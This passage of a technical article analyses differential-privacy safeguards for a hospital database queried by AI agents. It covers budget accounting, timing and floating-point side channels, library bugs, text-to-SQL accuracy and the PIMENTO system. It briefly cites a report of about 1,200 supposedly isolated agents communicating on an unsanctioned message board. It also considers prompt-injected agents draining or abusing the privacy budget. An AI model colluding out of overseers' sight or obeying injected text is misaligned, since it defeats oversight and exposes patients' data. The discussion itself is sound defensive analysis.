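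Snowflake's *Querying data protected by differential privacy* gives an example in which the weekly privacy budget limit is 233, each aggregate uses 0.6, and an estimated 996 aggregates can run before the limit is reached. (At 0.6 each, simple addition would allow only 388, so the figures may be illustrative.) Identical queries use more of the budget each time they run, so rerunning a query with two aggregates in this example uses another 1.2.

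Snowflake justifies the reset on the grounds that tables receive new data, about which the analyst has learned nothing. That applies to patients who arrive after the reset, but the old patients are usually still in the table. If the hospital refreshed its budget of 5 every week, the bound on total privacy loss for a woman whose records stayed there all year would be 260. With Snowflake's example limit, it would be 12,116.

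Neither figure gives much protection in practice. An agent that asked for the same count ten times a week, at ε = 0.5 per query, would have 520 answers after a year, and their average would typically differ from the exact count by about 0.1. The weekly limit would still hold for each week's answers, but an attacker can save old answers and average them with new ones.

Snowflake also lets an administrator manually reset the tally when analysts have used up budget by mistake. This restores the budget, but the analysts keep the answers they already received.

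Snowflake defends looser settings by arguing that real attackers are weaker than those in academic papers, and that analysts won't risk losing access to valuable data. That is reasonable for a business partner with a contract, but much less convincing for an agent hijacked through prompt injection, because the person behind the attack has no access to lose.

A safer refresh gives new budget only to new data. In the hospital, June's budget would cover only queries on June's records, and a query on the whole year would draw on all twelve budgets. Each month's records would have a permanent limit of 5. The total for a patient treated every month could still reach 60, so the hospital would need a lower monthly limit to protect her across the whole year.

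Patients can learn little from "ε = 5" unless the hospital also states how often the budget refreshes and how long their records stay in use. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy accounting in systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, concludes that budget reporting has not kept up with the move from single answers to services that run continuously.

### Per agent, per analyst or per dataset

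Suppose four analysts each run five agents on the hospital's data. The hospital could set a limit for each agent, each analyst or the whole dataset.

| Limit applies to | Example limit (ε) | Total if everyone pools answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 0.5 | 10 | Every extra agent brings more budget |
| Each analyst | 2 | 8 | Analysts can share answers |
| The whole dataset | 5 | 5 | One agent can use up everything |

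A per-agent limit protects patients only if the agents don't share the answers they receive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's account of a hacking incident, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Separate privacy limits can fail even when nobody colludes. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen, found during work on a planned web standard that lets advertisers measure sales without tracking people. The paper proves that in both cases the privacy loss to a single party can grow in proportion to the number of parties.

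Giving each analyst a separate privacy budget can miss some privacy loss when answers influence later data. Suppose a hospital opens a new clinic because of one analyst's noisy count, and a second analyst then counts the clinic's patients. The second analyst learns something about the first one's answer, and so about the patients whose records were used for it, but has a budget that covers only their own queries.

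The second occurs when agents have both separate limits and a shared one. Suppose one agent asks many further questions only if its first answer is high. If another agent then reaches the shared limit, it can infer that this answer was probably high, and its own budget doesn't account for that information either.

A single limit for the whole dataset covers both cases, because the total includes the first party's answers. The hospital should therefore base its privacy guarantee on the dataset's budget and treat smaller limits as quotas within it.

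A more fine-grained approach keeps a separate privacy budget for each patient. *Private-RAG* (2025) describes individual privacy filters, which exclude a person's record from further calculations once that person's budget runs out. The second query in the two-count attack left the woman out, so it would use none of her budget. This approach can allow many more queries when most of them concern few people. But the remaining budgets depend on the records, so the engine has to keep them secret. Later counts will also be too low because they omit patients whose budgets have run out.

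### Sharing noise between analysts

Giving each analyst independent noise wastes privacy budget when several of them ask similar questions. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a system that instead answers queries from noisy tables called synopses, such as a count of people for every combination of age, gender and education. The system tracks the budget in a grid with a row for each analyst and a column for each table, and it sets limits on each row, each column and the whole grid.

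If all the analysts pool their answers, the total privacy loss is at least the largest individual loss and at most the sum of them all. DProvDB achieves the lower bound for each table by reusing noise. Suppose Alice asks for a table at ε = 0.5 and Bob asks for the same one at ε = 0.3. The system creates a hidden, noisy master copy at ε = 0.5 and answers Alice from it. For Bob, it adds more Gaussian noise to the master copy. If the noise has variance σ² at ε = 0.5 and σ′² at ε = 0.3, the added noise has variance σ′² − σ². Because Bob's version only post-processes the master copy, the total loss is at most 0.5 even if he and Alice pool their answers.

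If Bob later wants the table at ε = 0.7, DProvDB makes a fresh copy at 0.2 and merges it with the old one, giving more weight to the less noisy copy. If Alice then asks again at 0.6, her answer also comes from the merged copy. The four requests add up to 2.1, but the total loss is 0.7.

The merged copy is less accurate than one made at ε = 0.7 from the start. If the noise's standard deviation is inversely proportional to ε, the merged copy's noise variance is about 70% higher. An agent that works up to the accuracy it needs in steps therefore gets a worse result than one that requests that accuracy immediately.

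Zhang and He tested DProvDB with two analysts who each sent 4,000 random queries about ranges of values in census data. DProvDB answered more queries within a fixed privacy budget than any of the four systems they compared it with. Most of the gain came from saving the tables. The shared noise helped little with two analysts, but its advantage grew with the number of analysts.

In another test, which more closely resembles how an agent explores data, analysts searched step by step for groups with few records. The privacy budget used by Chorus, which adds fresh noise to every answer, rose steadily with the number of queries, while the budget used by DProvDB stayed almost constant.

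DProvDB protects single rows, so the hospital would have to adapt it to protect whole patients. It can answer only questions that its tables cover. A table with a separate count for each year of age lets agents ask about any age range without using more of the privacy budget, but the answer for a forty-year range is the sum of forty noisy counts, so its noise is about six times that of a single count.

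### When an agent uses up the budget

A dataset-wide privacy budget protects patients from a hostile agent, but it also lets that agent block other analysts by sending valid, pointless queries until the budget is used up. A faulty agent stuck in a loop has the same effect. Even normal use can be unfair, since an outside researcher who asks first may leave no budget for the hospital's own staff.

In the web standard that Tholoniat and colleagues studied, any website can ask a browser for a report, so an attacker could register many domains and use them to drain a user's privacy budget. Their system, Big Bird, limits how much of the shared budget each site can use and how many sites' quotas a single user action, such as visiting a page, can activate. Without more real user actions, registering extra domains doesn't let the attacker do more damage. The draft standard has adopted this mechanism.

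The hospital could likewise tie quotas to questions from its staff. For example, it could reserve 1 of its budget of 5 for urgent work and allow 0.2 for each question a logged-in staff member submits. All agents working on a question would share that 0.2, so starting more agents wouldn't increase it. An attacker who controls the agents could still waste the allowance for every question the agents receive, but couldn't use the rest of the budget.

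The remaining ε of 4 would cover only 20 questions, each using two counts at ε = 0.1 per count. An analyst who needed ten counts would have to accept much noisier answers or wait for someone to approve a larger share. Ordinary work might also stop while the reserve for urgent work goes unused.

Another option is DProvDB, which gives each analyst a privilege level and sets their limit in proportion to it. With a total privacy budget of 5 and two analysts at levels 1 and 4, its shared-noise method sets their limits at 1.25 and 5. This stops the first analyst from using up the budget but not the second, so high privileges are unsuitable for agents that read untrusted documents.

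Before running a query, the engine can help a well-behaved agent avoid waste by reporting how much of the privacy budget the query would use, how much remains, and any saved answer that would do instead. These reports draw on the patients' records only through answers already released, so they cause no further privacy loss. Once the budget is used up, agents can keep using the saved answers, but answering a new question about the same patients would require the hospital to weaken its privacy guarantee.

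## Leaks that bypass the noise

The privacy proof bounds what an attacker can learn from the transcript, defined as the list of queries, answers and refusals. A real engine also takes time to respond, sometimes fails, and calculates with rounded numbers. If one patient's records affect any of these in a way the proof doesn't cover, the noise added to the answer doesn't hide that effect.

### Time, state and budget

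*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) studies PINQ and Airavat, a similar system for large datasets. In both, an analyst can supply a function that runs once on each row, and the system combines the results and adds noise. The paper looks for ways such a function could pass on what it found in a row besides its returned result.

The simplest leak is through timing. A function can return zero for every row but run slowly when it reaches a certain person's row. The answer is then zero plus noise, which both systems treat as harmless, but the delay shows that the person is in the data.

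A function can also store something it saw in one row and use it in later ones. One person's row then changes the contributions of many other people, and the noise is too small to hide the total effect. Finally, if a system works out a query's ε while the query runs, a function can use extra budget when it finds a certain row, and the analyst can detect that row by checking how much budget is left.

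PINQ's prototype was vulnerable to all three attacks. Airavat fixed each query's ε in advance, which closed the budget channel. It also stopped functions from storing information between rows, but it did so by rejecting the whole query as "not differentially private", and the rejection could reveal that a particular row existed. Airavat's designers knew that running time could leak information but argued that it leaked very little. Haeberlen and colleagues replied that even one bit is too much when it answers a sensitive question about a named person.

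*Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (Boenisch, Munz and colleagues, 2021) notes that both systems gave the attacker a full programming language. The hospital's query language has no user functions, and the engine calculates ε before it opens the data, so the state and budget channels are closed. The timing channel is still open, because ordinary filters and joins also take longer on some data than on others.

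### Fixed running times

Haeberlen and colleagues built Fuzz, a system that gives the function the same fixed time on every row. If the function finishes early, Fuzz waits. If it runs over, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value for that row.

The default value doesn't create a new leak. Each run of the function processes only one row, so removing a person changes at most one contribution, and the default lies within the range that the sensitivity already accounts for. Stopping the whole query would be unsafe, because one person's row could then determine whether the analyst got an answer.

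The researchers tested five hostile queries on data with and without a particular person. On an unprotected system, four of them took over a second longer when the person was present. With Fuzz, the difference was less than a microsecond for all five. However, three ordinary queries on 10,000 rows took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long with Fuzz as on the unprotected system, mostly because Fuzz adds deliberate delays. Fuzz also makes the size of the database public, because the total time depends on it.

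These results assume that the attacker can reach the engine only over a network. Haeberlen and colleagues consider covert channels essentially impossible to eliminate if the attacker can run programs on the same computer, because processor use, disk activity and memory caches all leak information. An agent that can execute code should therefore run on a different machine from the engine.

### Random delays

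Another option is to treat the running time as part of the answer and add noise to it too. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024) works out how much delay is needed for the answer and the running time together to satisfy differential privacy.

Suppose removing one patient changes the running time by at most t. The engine waits for a random time drawn from a discrete Laplace distribution with centre μ and scale t/ε. It can't wait for a negative time, so it cuts the distribution off at zero, and the cut-off makes a positive δ necessary:

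$$\delta=2e^{-\varepsilon(\mu-t)/t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu=t\left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

If t is one millisecond, the timing ε is 1 and δ is 10⁻⁶, the typical delay is about 16 milliseconds. The timing ε comes out of the same privacy budget as the ε for the answer, so a count at ε = 0.5 would use 1.5 in total. Lowering the timing ε to 0.05 would cut the total to 0.55 but raise the typical delay to about 0.3 seconds. The longer delay is usually the better choice, since the hospital can spare the time more easily than the privacy budget.

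Finding t is difficult. A database may switch to a different way of running a query when a table passes a certain size, so one patient's records could change the running time by far more than the time it takes to read them. Ratliff and Vadhan also prove that no such t exists for programs whose running time grows faster than the size of the data, such as a typical sort, unless that size has a limit. They prove their guarantees for an idealized computer on which every instruction takes the same time, and leave protection against measurements of real running time to future work. *MammothDP* (2026), which describes a method for training decision trees on private data, also proves its timing guarantee for an idealized machine.

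If the hospital publishes an upper limit on the number of patients, it can avoid both the delay's ε and its δ by making every query take as long as the slowest possible one. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2025) proves that if the size is kept secret, a program with δ = 0 must sometimes give a useless answer. The program must have some chance of stopping as quickly on a large dataset as on an empty one, which leaves it no time to compute anything informative. On the paper's main model of a computer, the chance of this shrinks as the dataset grows, but on weaker models it does not.

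A hospital's simplest solution is probably to publish a generous time limit. The engine could release every answer exactly ten seconds after accepting the query, provided that no permitted query on any permitted dataset takes longer. An agent that used the whole budget on 77 queries in a row would wait about 13 minutes in total.

### Errors that help an agent repair its query

Agents rely on error messages to repair their queries. The engine can safely return any message it could have produced without reading the patients' records, in as much detail as the agent needs. The same rule applies to the validator's reasons for rejecting a proposal.

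Other errors depend on the data. Suppose an analyst asks for the average dose per kilogram of body weight, and one patient's weight is recorded as zero. An ordinary database may stop with a division error, which reveals that the selected patients include someone with a recorded weight of zero. Overflow, text that won't convert to a number and running out of memory can leak information in the same way. Replacing the message with "query failed" hides the cause but still reveals that an error occurred.

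The engine therefore has to prevent these errors. Before running the query, it can replace each operation that might fail with a version that always returns a value. Division by zero, for example, could return a default chosen in advance, which the engine then clips like any other value. As in Fuzz, the default must replace only the value for the patient whose record caused the error. If the engine replaced the whole answer because of one bad record, removing that patient could change the result by any amount.

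Software often handles such values badly. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) tested how differential privacy libraries deal with infinity and NaN ("not a number"). Comparisons with NaN are usually false, so a NaN can pass the check that is supposed to clip it. Most of the libraries either crashed or passed the NaN into the final answer. Only Google's handled these values consistently, by filtering them out or by raising a controlled error before using any privacy budget. Filtering is safer for an engine that answers an agent's queries, because even a controlled error reveals something if a patient's record caused it.

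Some failures, such as a full disk, are impossible to rule out. The engine can report them to hospital staff and rerun the query under its existing budget reservation. If the engine still can't answer, the agent will notice, so the hospital has to make such failures very rare and count their probability towards δ.

An agent also needs somewhere to try out its queries. The hospital can give it a database with the real schema and invented patients, where it can see every error in full. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly suggest that analysts choose time limits by testing their queries on databases they make up themselves.

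### Refusals, row counts, logs and query plans

The test for error messages also works for everything else an agent might see. The test is whether the engine could have produced the output from the query, the schema, the ledger and earlier released answers alone.

| Signal | Safe to show the agent | Keep inside the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The query breaks a rule or exceeds the budget | The exact count was too small to publish |
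| Row count | The number of groups on a public list | Rows scanned or matched |
| Log | The query, its ε and the released answer | Exact results, failed rows, the time each step took |
| Query plan | A plan based only on the schema | A plan or cost estimate based on the stored data |

Query plans can leak data, which is easy to overlook because the database produces them before it runs the query. A planner typically uses stored statistics, such as the size of each table and its most common values, to estimate how many rows will match. An estimate of twelve matching rows is therefore a rough count with no noise added.

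Logs can leak exact figures when an agent can read them. A hospital might ask an agent to find out why queries are slow and give it access to the engine's logs and monitoring charts. The engine should keep two logs and record exact figures only in the one that agents can't open.

### Rounding errors in the noise

The privacy proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually approximate them with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and so are more closely spaced near zero.

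On a computer that keeps four significant digits, if the true answer is 0 and the noise is 0.01234, the engine releases 0.01234. If the true answer is 1, the engine would need noise of −0.98766 to release the same number, but it can store only −0.9877 or −0.9876, which give 0.0123 or 0.0124. An analyst who sees 0.01234 therefore knows that the true answer was not 1. That output has a positive probability when the true answer is 0 and zero probability when it is 1, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

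Mironov demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2012. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) reports that all four public libraries evaluated at the time were vulnerable. Mironov's remedy, the snapping mechanism, rounds the noisy answer to a multiple of a power of two at least as large as the noise scale, and limits it to a fixed range. The possible outputs are then the same whatever the data. For the hospital's count, with noise of scale 2, the engine would release only even numbers. The rounding makes answers less accurate, and ε rises slightly.

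Many libraries chose other fixes, and some of those failed. In *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) examined IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, which generated noise more carefully but still added it to the exact answer without rounding the result. The four-digit problem therefore remained. With noise of scale 1, about 25% of outputs were possible for a true answer of 0 but not for 1.

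Haney and colleagues' own fix, built into the Tumult platform, starts with the whole range of possible results and repeatedly chooses a smaller part at random until every number in that part rounds to the same floating-point number. It never calculates an exact noise value. The output has the same distribution as an exact noisy answer rounded afterwards, and rounding is post-processing, so the original guarantee holds. The software produced 30,000 samples a second, which is ample for a query engine. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) also relies on post-processing to let a discrete mechanism keep the guarantees already proved for Gaussian noise.

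For counts, the engine can avoid fractions by adding discrete noise, which is always a whole number. Google's library and the US Census Bureau both do this. But discrete noise can bring back the timing problem. In one common method, software repeats a random trial until it succeeds, and the number of attempts sets the size of the noise. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, timed that method and a different one in Google's library. In both, larger noise took longer to generate. Someone who knew the exact size of the noise could add or subtract it to narrow the true count to at most two values.

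Jin and colleagues then tried to tell apart two datasets that differed in one person's contribution to a sum. They succeeded 69% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% of the time at higher values of ε, none above 10. These rates don't show how much the timing helped, because by the Laplace formula, an attacker who ignored the timing and picked whichever exact sum was closer to the noisy one would be right 69.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10. The link between time and noise, which Jin and colleagues measured over millions of runs, is firmer evidence of a leak.

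Waiting until a fixed 41 microseconds had passed added 10.5% to the running time. In that time, 99.5% of noise values could be generated. Slower draws count towards δ, so a hospital aiming for a δ of one in a million would need a longer wait. The hospital could also generate the noise in advance, as Jin and colleagues suggest, and use each value once.

### Sums that exceed their stated sensitivity

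If the engine underestimates the sensitivity, it adds too little noise, even if it generates that noise perfectly. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) found that essentially all libraries underestimated it when adding numbers, because a computer's sum can differ from the mathematical one.

Whole numbers can overflow. An eight-bit total can hold values from −128 to 127, and on many systems, adding 1 to 127 gives −128, so one patient who contributes 1 can change the total by 255. Larger number types overflow less often, but the jump is far bigger when they do. With floating-point numbers, every addition may round the running total, so one extra record can affect the rounding of all later additions, and the order of the records can also change the result.

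Casacuberta and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit such errors to extract information about individuals, and several libraries changed their code in response. The proposed fixes include limiting the number of records, summing positive and negative values separately, and converting floating-point numbers to integers.

The hospital can combine the first and last of these. If the engine stores bills in whole cents and caps each patient's total at $10,000, each patient adds at most one million cents to the sum. A standard 64-bit integer would overflow only after about nine trillion patients, and integer addition gives the same result in any order.

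### What tests and proofs can establish

Ordinary software tests rarely catch these faults, because a wrong noisy answer looks much like a right one. Cebere and colleagues built a tool that runs a program twice, on datasets that differ by one record. In the second run, it makes every noise function return the same output as in the first. Everything after the noise should then be identical, so any difference in the steps the program takes or in its settings is a leak. The tool also checks whether the exact values entering each noise function differ between the runs by more than the stated sensitivity.

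The researchers examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. SmartNoise's covariance function clipped the data but then used the unclipped version. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data software ran two private calculations on the same column but recorded the ε of only one. dpmm took the range of possible values directly from the private data. None of these errors was in the mathematics of the noise.

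A clean result proves much less than a failed one because the tool checks only the datasets and program paths that someone thought to test. It also compares only values, so it wouldn't detect a difference that appeared only in the running time.

Formal verification can cover every case, but so far only for small parts of an engine. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a library written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Over 12,000 lines of proof establish that its discrete Laplace and Gaussian samplers produce the right distributions, and that basic rules such as composition hold. Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in its differential privacy product. However, a sampler that produces the right distribution may still vary in running time. SampCert's samplers and one of the implementations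 that Jin and colleagues timed use algorithms from the same paper.

Susag and Hsu verify floating-point code directly, using a tool that calculates the exact probability of every possible output. For the ordinary Laplace mechanism, it found outputs that were possible for only one of two neighbouring answers. It also confirmed that the snapping mechanism, with ε set to 1, satisfied the slightly weaker bound of 1.06 that the theory predicts. To make this feasible, they used 16-bit numbers and checked a single pair of true answers, 0 and 1. The Laplace sampler then had only 2,048 possible random inputs, compared with about nine quadrillion at the usual 64 bits.

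A hospital could use a verified sampler for the noise and run an audit like Cebere and colleagues' after every change to the engine. People would still need to carefully review the validator, the SQL generator and the ledger. The hospital would also have to trust the database, the operating system and the hardware.

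## Accuracy of the answers and the choice of query

A private answer can be wrong for three reasons. The model may have translated the question into the wrong query, the engine's caps may have removed part of the total, and the engine has added noise. The engine's published margin of error covers only the noise.

Suppose the analyst asks how much the hospital billed in 2025, and the correct figure is $10 million. The model writes a query that includes cancelled bills, which adds $800,000. Clipping 50 patients' totals at $10,000 removes $2.5 million, as in the earlier example. The noise adds $12,000. The engine releases $8,312,000 with a 95% margin of $30,000, although the answer is $1,688,000 too low.

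Write q for the query the analyst wanted, q̂ for the one the model wrote, and q̂_c for the model's query after clipping. The total error is then

$$\underbrace{\hat q(D)-q(D)}_{\text{translation}}+\underbrace{\hat q_c(D)-\hat q(D)}_{\text{clipping}}+\underbrace{\eta}_{\text{noise}} .$$

Asking again and averaging the answers reduces only the last term, and every repeat with fresh noise uses more of the privacy budget.

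### Which errors the analyst can detect

Noise is the easiest error to allow for, because the engine knows its distribution and can publish the margin.

If no bill is negative, clipping can only lower a total, so the analyst can work out the direction of the clipping error but not its size. To find out whether the error matters, the analyst can ask how many patients have bills above the cap. That count has a sensitivity of 1, so at ε = 0.5 the answer would usually be within 6 of the true figure, 50. The analyst would then know that the total is too low and could ask again with a higher cap.

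Mistranslation is much harder to detect from the answer, and the noise removes some of the usual clues. If the model misspells a drug's name, an ordinary database returns exactly 0, which looks suspicious, but the engine might return 3 with a margin of 6, as it might for a rarely used drug. If 405 patients received a drug in 2024 and 412 in 2025, the analyst can't tell from a noisy count that the model queried the wrong year.

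The analyst has to read the accepted query. A typed plan with three filters is short enough for someone who can't program to read. The analyst can also check answers against each other. For example, the counts for men and women should add up to the total, within their margins of error. These checks work better on honest mistakes than on deliberate ones.

### How often models mistranslate

BIRD, a widely used benchmark, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases from fields such as finance and health care. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. The best published result that Dave and colleagues found on the official test set was 81.67%, from a 2025 system, compared with 92.96% for human experts. In March 2026, ReViSQL scored 93.2% on a smaller set of BIRD questions that experts had checked.

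Accuracy depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that its small model is 77% accurate on BIRD's simple test questions, 65% on moderate ones and 44% on challenging ones.

Spider 2.0 uses company databases that often have over 1,000 columns. The leaderboard for its 547-question Snowflake section, on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page, lists scores of 23.58% for an agent built on o1-preview, a 2024 model, and 90.31% for a system called Native mini.

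Scores vary widely between systems and between sets of databases. Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, compiled 900 questions about the database of DevRev, a software company where several of them work. The database stores lists and records inside single fields. Their system, designed for such data, answered 91.7% of the questions correctly, 54.6 percentage points more than the next-best system they tested. *SERL-SQL* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.56% on BIRD's development set but only 26.78% on another section of Spider 2.0.

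Some of the best results also depend on preparation. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% on Spider 2.0's Snowflake questions, the third-highest score at the time, and attributes much of it to a curated semantic layer for each database. Evidence for models without such help is more limited. On *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), whose queries also call AI functions inside the database, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 70.3% with a minimal set of tools. The commercial research firm AIMultiple reports 86.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 on its own test, but counts only questions the model had routed correctly.

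All these scores are approximate. Dave and colleagues report that experts found annotation errors in more than half of the questions they audited from BIRD's small development set and from Spider 2.0's Snowflake section. A system can therefore score well partly by matching faulty reference answers. A wrong query can also return the right result by coincidence, especially on a small database.

The hospital's questions are mostly short counts, so a good model should do better on them than on these benchmarks. Restricting the model to defined concepts, as in Ai's bounded planning, should help further. But many leading systems run draft queries on the database and use the results to correct their mistakes. The hospital's model can't do that with real records, because its next query could reveal those results.

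Vague questions are another difficulty. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) tested models on tasks that required asking for clarification and handling follow-up questions. GPT-5, a 2025 model, completed 8.67% of the tasks in a conversational setting and 17.00% when it could act as an agent. Newer models have probably improved, but an analyst who asks for "recent patients" should still check which dates the query used.

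### Two routes to the same count

Even a correct query can give a less accurate answer than necessary. PIMENTO, the system by Sadia and colleagues, tries to find the version of a query that needs the least noise.

Their example is the question "How many patients were prescribed drug X by cardiologists?" One query that answers it joins prescriptions directly to employees, and another joins medication orders to visits and then to employees. Both return the same number, but the first may link one cardiologist to hundreds of prescriptions, while the second may link each visit to only a few orders. If changing one row could affect 300 results in the first query and 5 in the second, the first would need roughly 60 times as much noise.

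Neither route is always better, because the sensitivity bound PIMENTO uses, residual sensitivity, depends on the data. Training a model to prefer one kind of query therefore doesn't solve the problem. If the engine compared ten candidates directly on the real records, its choice would leak information. It could make the comparison private, but each sensitivity it checked would use some of the privacy budget.

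### Searching on a synthetic copy

PIMENTO first uses a differentially private generator called PrivPetal to create a synthetic database, an artificial copy with the same tables. This uses ε_syn of the budget once. Everything the system then does with the copy is post-processing, so it can test any number of queries there without using more of the budget.

It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds many candidates step by step and spends more time on the promising ones. At each step, a language model can choose what to count, add a table with its join and filter, or stop. The search starts from several queries that the model writes in the ordinary way, and it gives each finished query two rewards.

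The correctness reward measures agreement. PIMENTO runs the queries on the synthetic copy and groups those that return the same answer. If the search has produced M valid queries and |C| of them, including q, share q's answer, then

$$R_{\text{corr}}(q)=\frac{|C|-1}{M-1}.$$

If seven of ten queries return the same answer, each of the seven scores 6/9, or 0.67. This method fails when the model misreads the question the same way each time, because the wrong queries then return matching answers.

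The sensitivity reward has to determine which table in a join is responsible for the noise. PIMENTO uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. For a query with a set V of n tables, table i receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{U\subseteq V\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|U|!\,(n-|U|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[W(U\cup\{i\})-W(U)\big],$$

where W(U) is the part of the sensitivity calculation that involves only the tables in U. The formula averages the effect of adding table i over every order in which the query could have added its tables, and the shares add up to the query's whole sensitivity. A table that raises the sensitivity earns a penalty for the step that added it, and one that lowers it earns a bonus.

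At the end, PIMENTO picks the query with the lowest sensitivity from the largest group of agreeing queries, so agreement takes priority over low noise. It then runs that query on the real database, calculates the noise from the real data and releases the answer at ε_rel.

The privacy proof is short because PIMENTO uses the real data only twice, to make the synthetic copy and to compute the final answer. The synthetic copy satisfies (ε_syn, δ_syn)-DP. Once the copy is fixed, the choice of query does not depend on the real records, and the final answer satisfies (ε_rel, δ_rel)-DP. By composition, PIMENTO satisfies (ε_syn + ε_rel, δ_syn + δ_rel)-DP.

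### What the search achieves

Sadia and colleagues tested PIMENTO on 886 questions from five existing benchmarks, with ε_syn = 1.6 and ε = 1 for each answer. They counted a success when the system chose a query that was correct and had the lowest sensitivity among the known correct versions. For the zero-shot figures, the same models wrote one query without the search.

| Model | Correct, zero-shot | Correct, PIMENTO | Correct and lowest sensitivity, zero-shot | Correct and lowest sensitivity, PIMENTO |
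|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL-32B | 77.7% | 81.8% | 49.1% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.7% | 83.0% | 28.7% | 74.6% |
| Phi-4 | 71.3% | 79.6% | 42.1% | 71.2% |

Most of the gain came from choosing queries with lower sensitivity. PIMENTO still chose a wrong query for about one question in five, so it does little to reduce mistranslation. Prompting XiYanSQL-32B to write a low-sensitivity query reduced its success rate from 49.1% to 37.2%. AlphaSQL, an ordinary tree search without the sensitivity reward, was correct 80.4% of the time with the same model but met both conditions only 35.6% of the time.

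The first answer uses a total ε of 2.6, including 1.6 for the copy. Later questions can reuse the copy, so each adds only 1. With the hospital's budget of 5, the copy would leave 3.4 for answers. Dividing 3.4 instead of 5 among the same number of answers means about 1.5 times as much noise in each, so the copy is worthwhile if better queries reduce the noise by more than that. Sadia and colleagues report that the better queries needed 4.1 to 9.6 times less noise than the models' ordinary queries or those written with the low-sensitivity prompt.

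The hospital would probably gain less. PIMENTO protects single rows, and its sensitivity bound does not depend on whether a query counts distinct patients. An engine that protects whole patients would give the cardiologists' question a sensitivity of 1 on either route, if the query counts each patient once and the staff table is public.

### Turning written policies into SQL views

PIMENTO's other half controls who may see which records. It's based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the people involved and the purpose determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. One example policy lets a senior physician share a diagnosis with a resident, a doctor in training, only if the purpose is treatment, the physician supervises the resident, and the resident belongs to the patient's care team.

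A language model translates each rule into SQL views, which are stored queries that define parts of the database. Separate views identify the physician, the resident, the patient, the diagnosis and the required relationships. The model does this once for each policy, before anyone asks a question. When resident 20 later requests diagnoses from physician 10, ordinary software inserts their numbers, collects everything the rules permit and removes everything they prohibit. It can release the remaining data without noise.

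Sadia and colleagues prove that the views authorize exactly what the policy allows, provided the model translates the policy faithfully. They measured its translations with F1, which combines the share of the model's mappings that were correct with the share of correct mappings it found. The overall F1 was 68.0% for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, 71.2% for California's consumer privacy law and 89.7% for the US children's online privacy law.

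PIMENTO also checks the views, for example to make sure every clause of the policy produced at least one. But a view can still be wrong. If the model leaves out the care-team condition, a resident could see the diagnoses of patients on other teams.

In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna on 150 requests for each of three laws, PIMENTO released prohibited information in 0.0%, 2.1% and 1.3% of cases. When the model instead received the policy in its prompt and answered directly, it released prohibited information in 18.0%, 52.3% and 44.3% of cases. PIMENTO leaked nothing when it used correct views written by people. The healthcare policy had the lowest F1 but no leaks, probably because most of its translation errors withheld data that the policy allowed.

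This half of PIMENTO therefore depends on the model unless people review its work. Review is feasible because staff can read a fixed set of views before the system goes live, which they couldn't do for every query an agent writes. The hospital should treat an unreviewed view like any other untrusted proposal.

PIMENTO can also combine the two halves. Under contextual differential privacy, it treats as public the records that the questioner is authorized to see and calculates the noise only from the others. Suppose removing any one of three patients would change an answer by 10, 6 or 2 respectively, and the questioner is authorized to see the records of the first two. The largest change from removing a protected patient is then 2, although adding a new patient could still change the answer by more. When the researchers authorized access to 90% of the main records, the average noise fell by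 11% to 56%, depending on the dataset.

This option makes a translation error more serious. If a view wrongly authorizes access to a woman's record, the engine leaves her out when it sets the noise, so her differential privacy protection fails too. Even with correct views, the weaker guarantee holds only against the person who asked. If a doctor passes the answer on, the noise may be too small to protect the doctor's own patients from the next reader. The hospital assumes that anyone may see a released answer, so it should keep standard differential privacy for its counts.

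### Does the noise make answers too inaccurate?

Critics of differential privacy, including Liu and colleagues, object that noise makes answers less useful. They are clearly right about small groups, such as the only four patients on the ward who received a drug. Lowering ε to protect patients over many queries makes the problem worse.

Larger populations reduce the problem because the noise doesn't grow with the count. A margin of 6 is 1.5% of 412. In a national database with 100 times as many patients, the count would be about 41,200, and the same margin would be 0.015% of it. Chance variation is also often larger than the noise. If the analyst wants to predict next year's demand from this year's 412 patients, chance variation alone gives a margin of about 39.8, and the noise raises it to 40.2. Neither point helps someone who studies a rare disease, unless several hospitals can combine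 their data.

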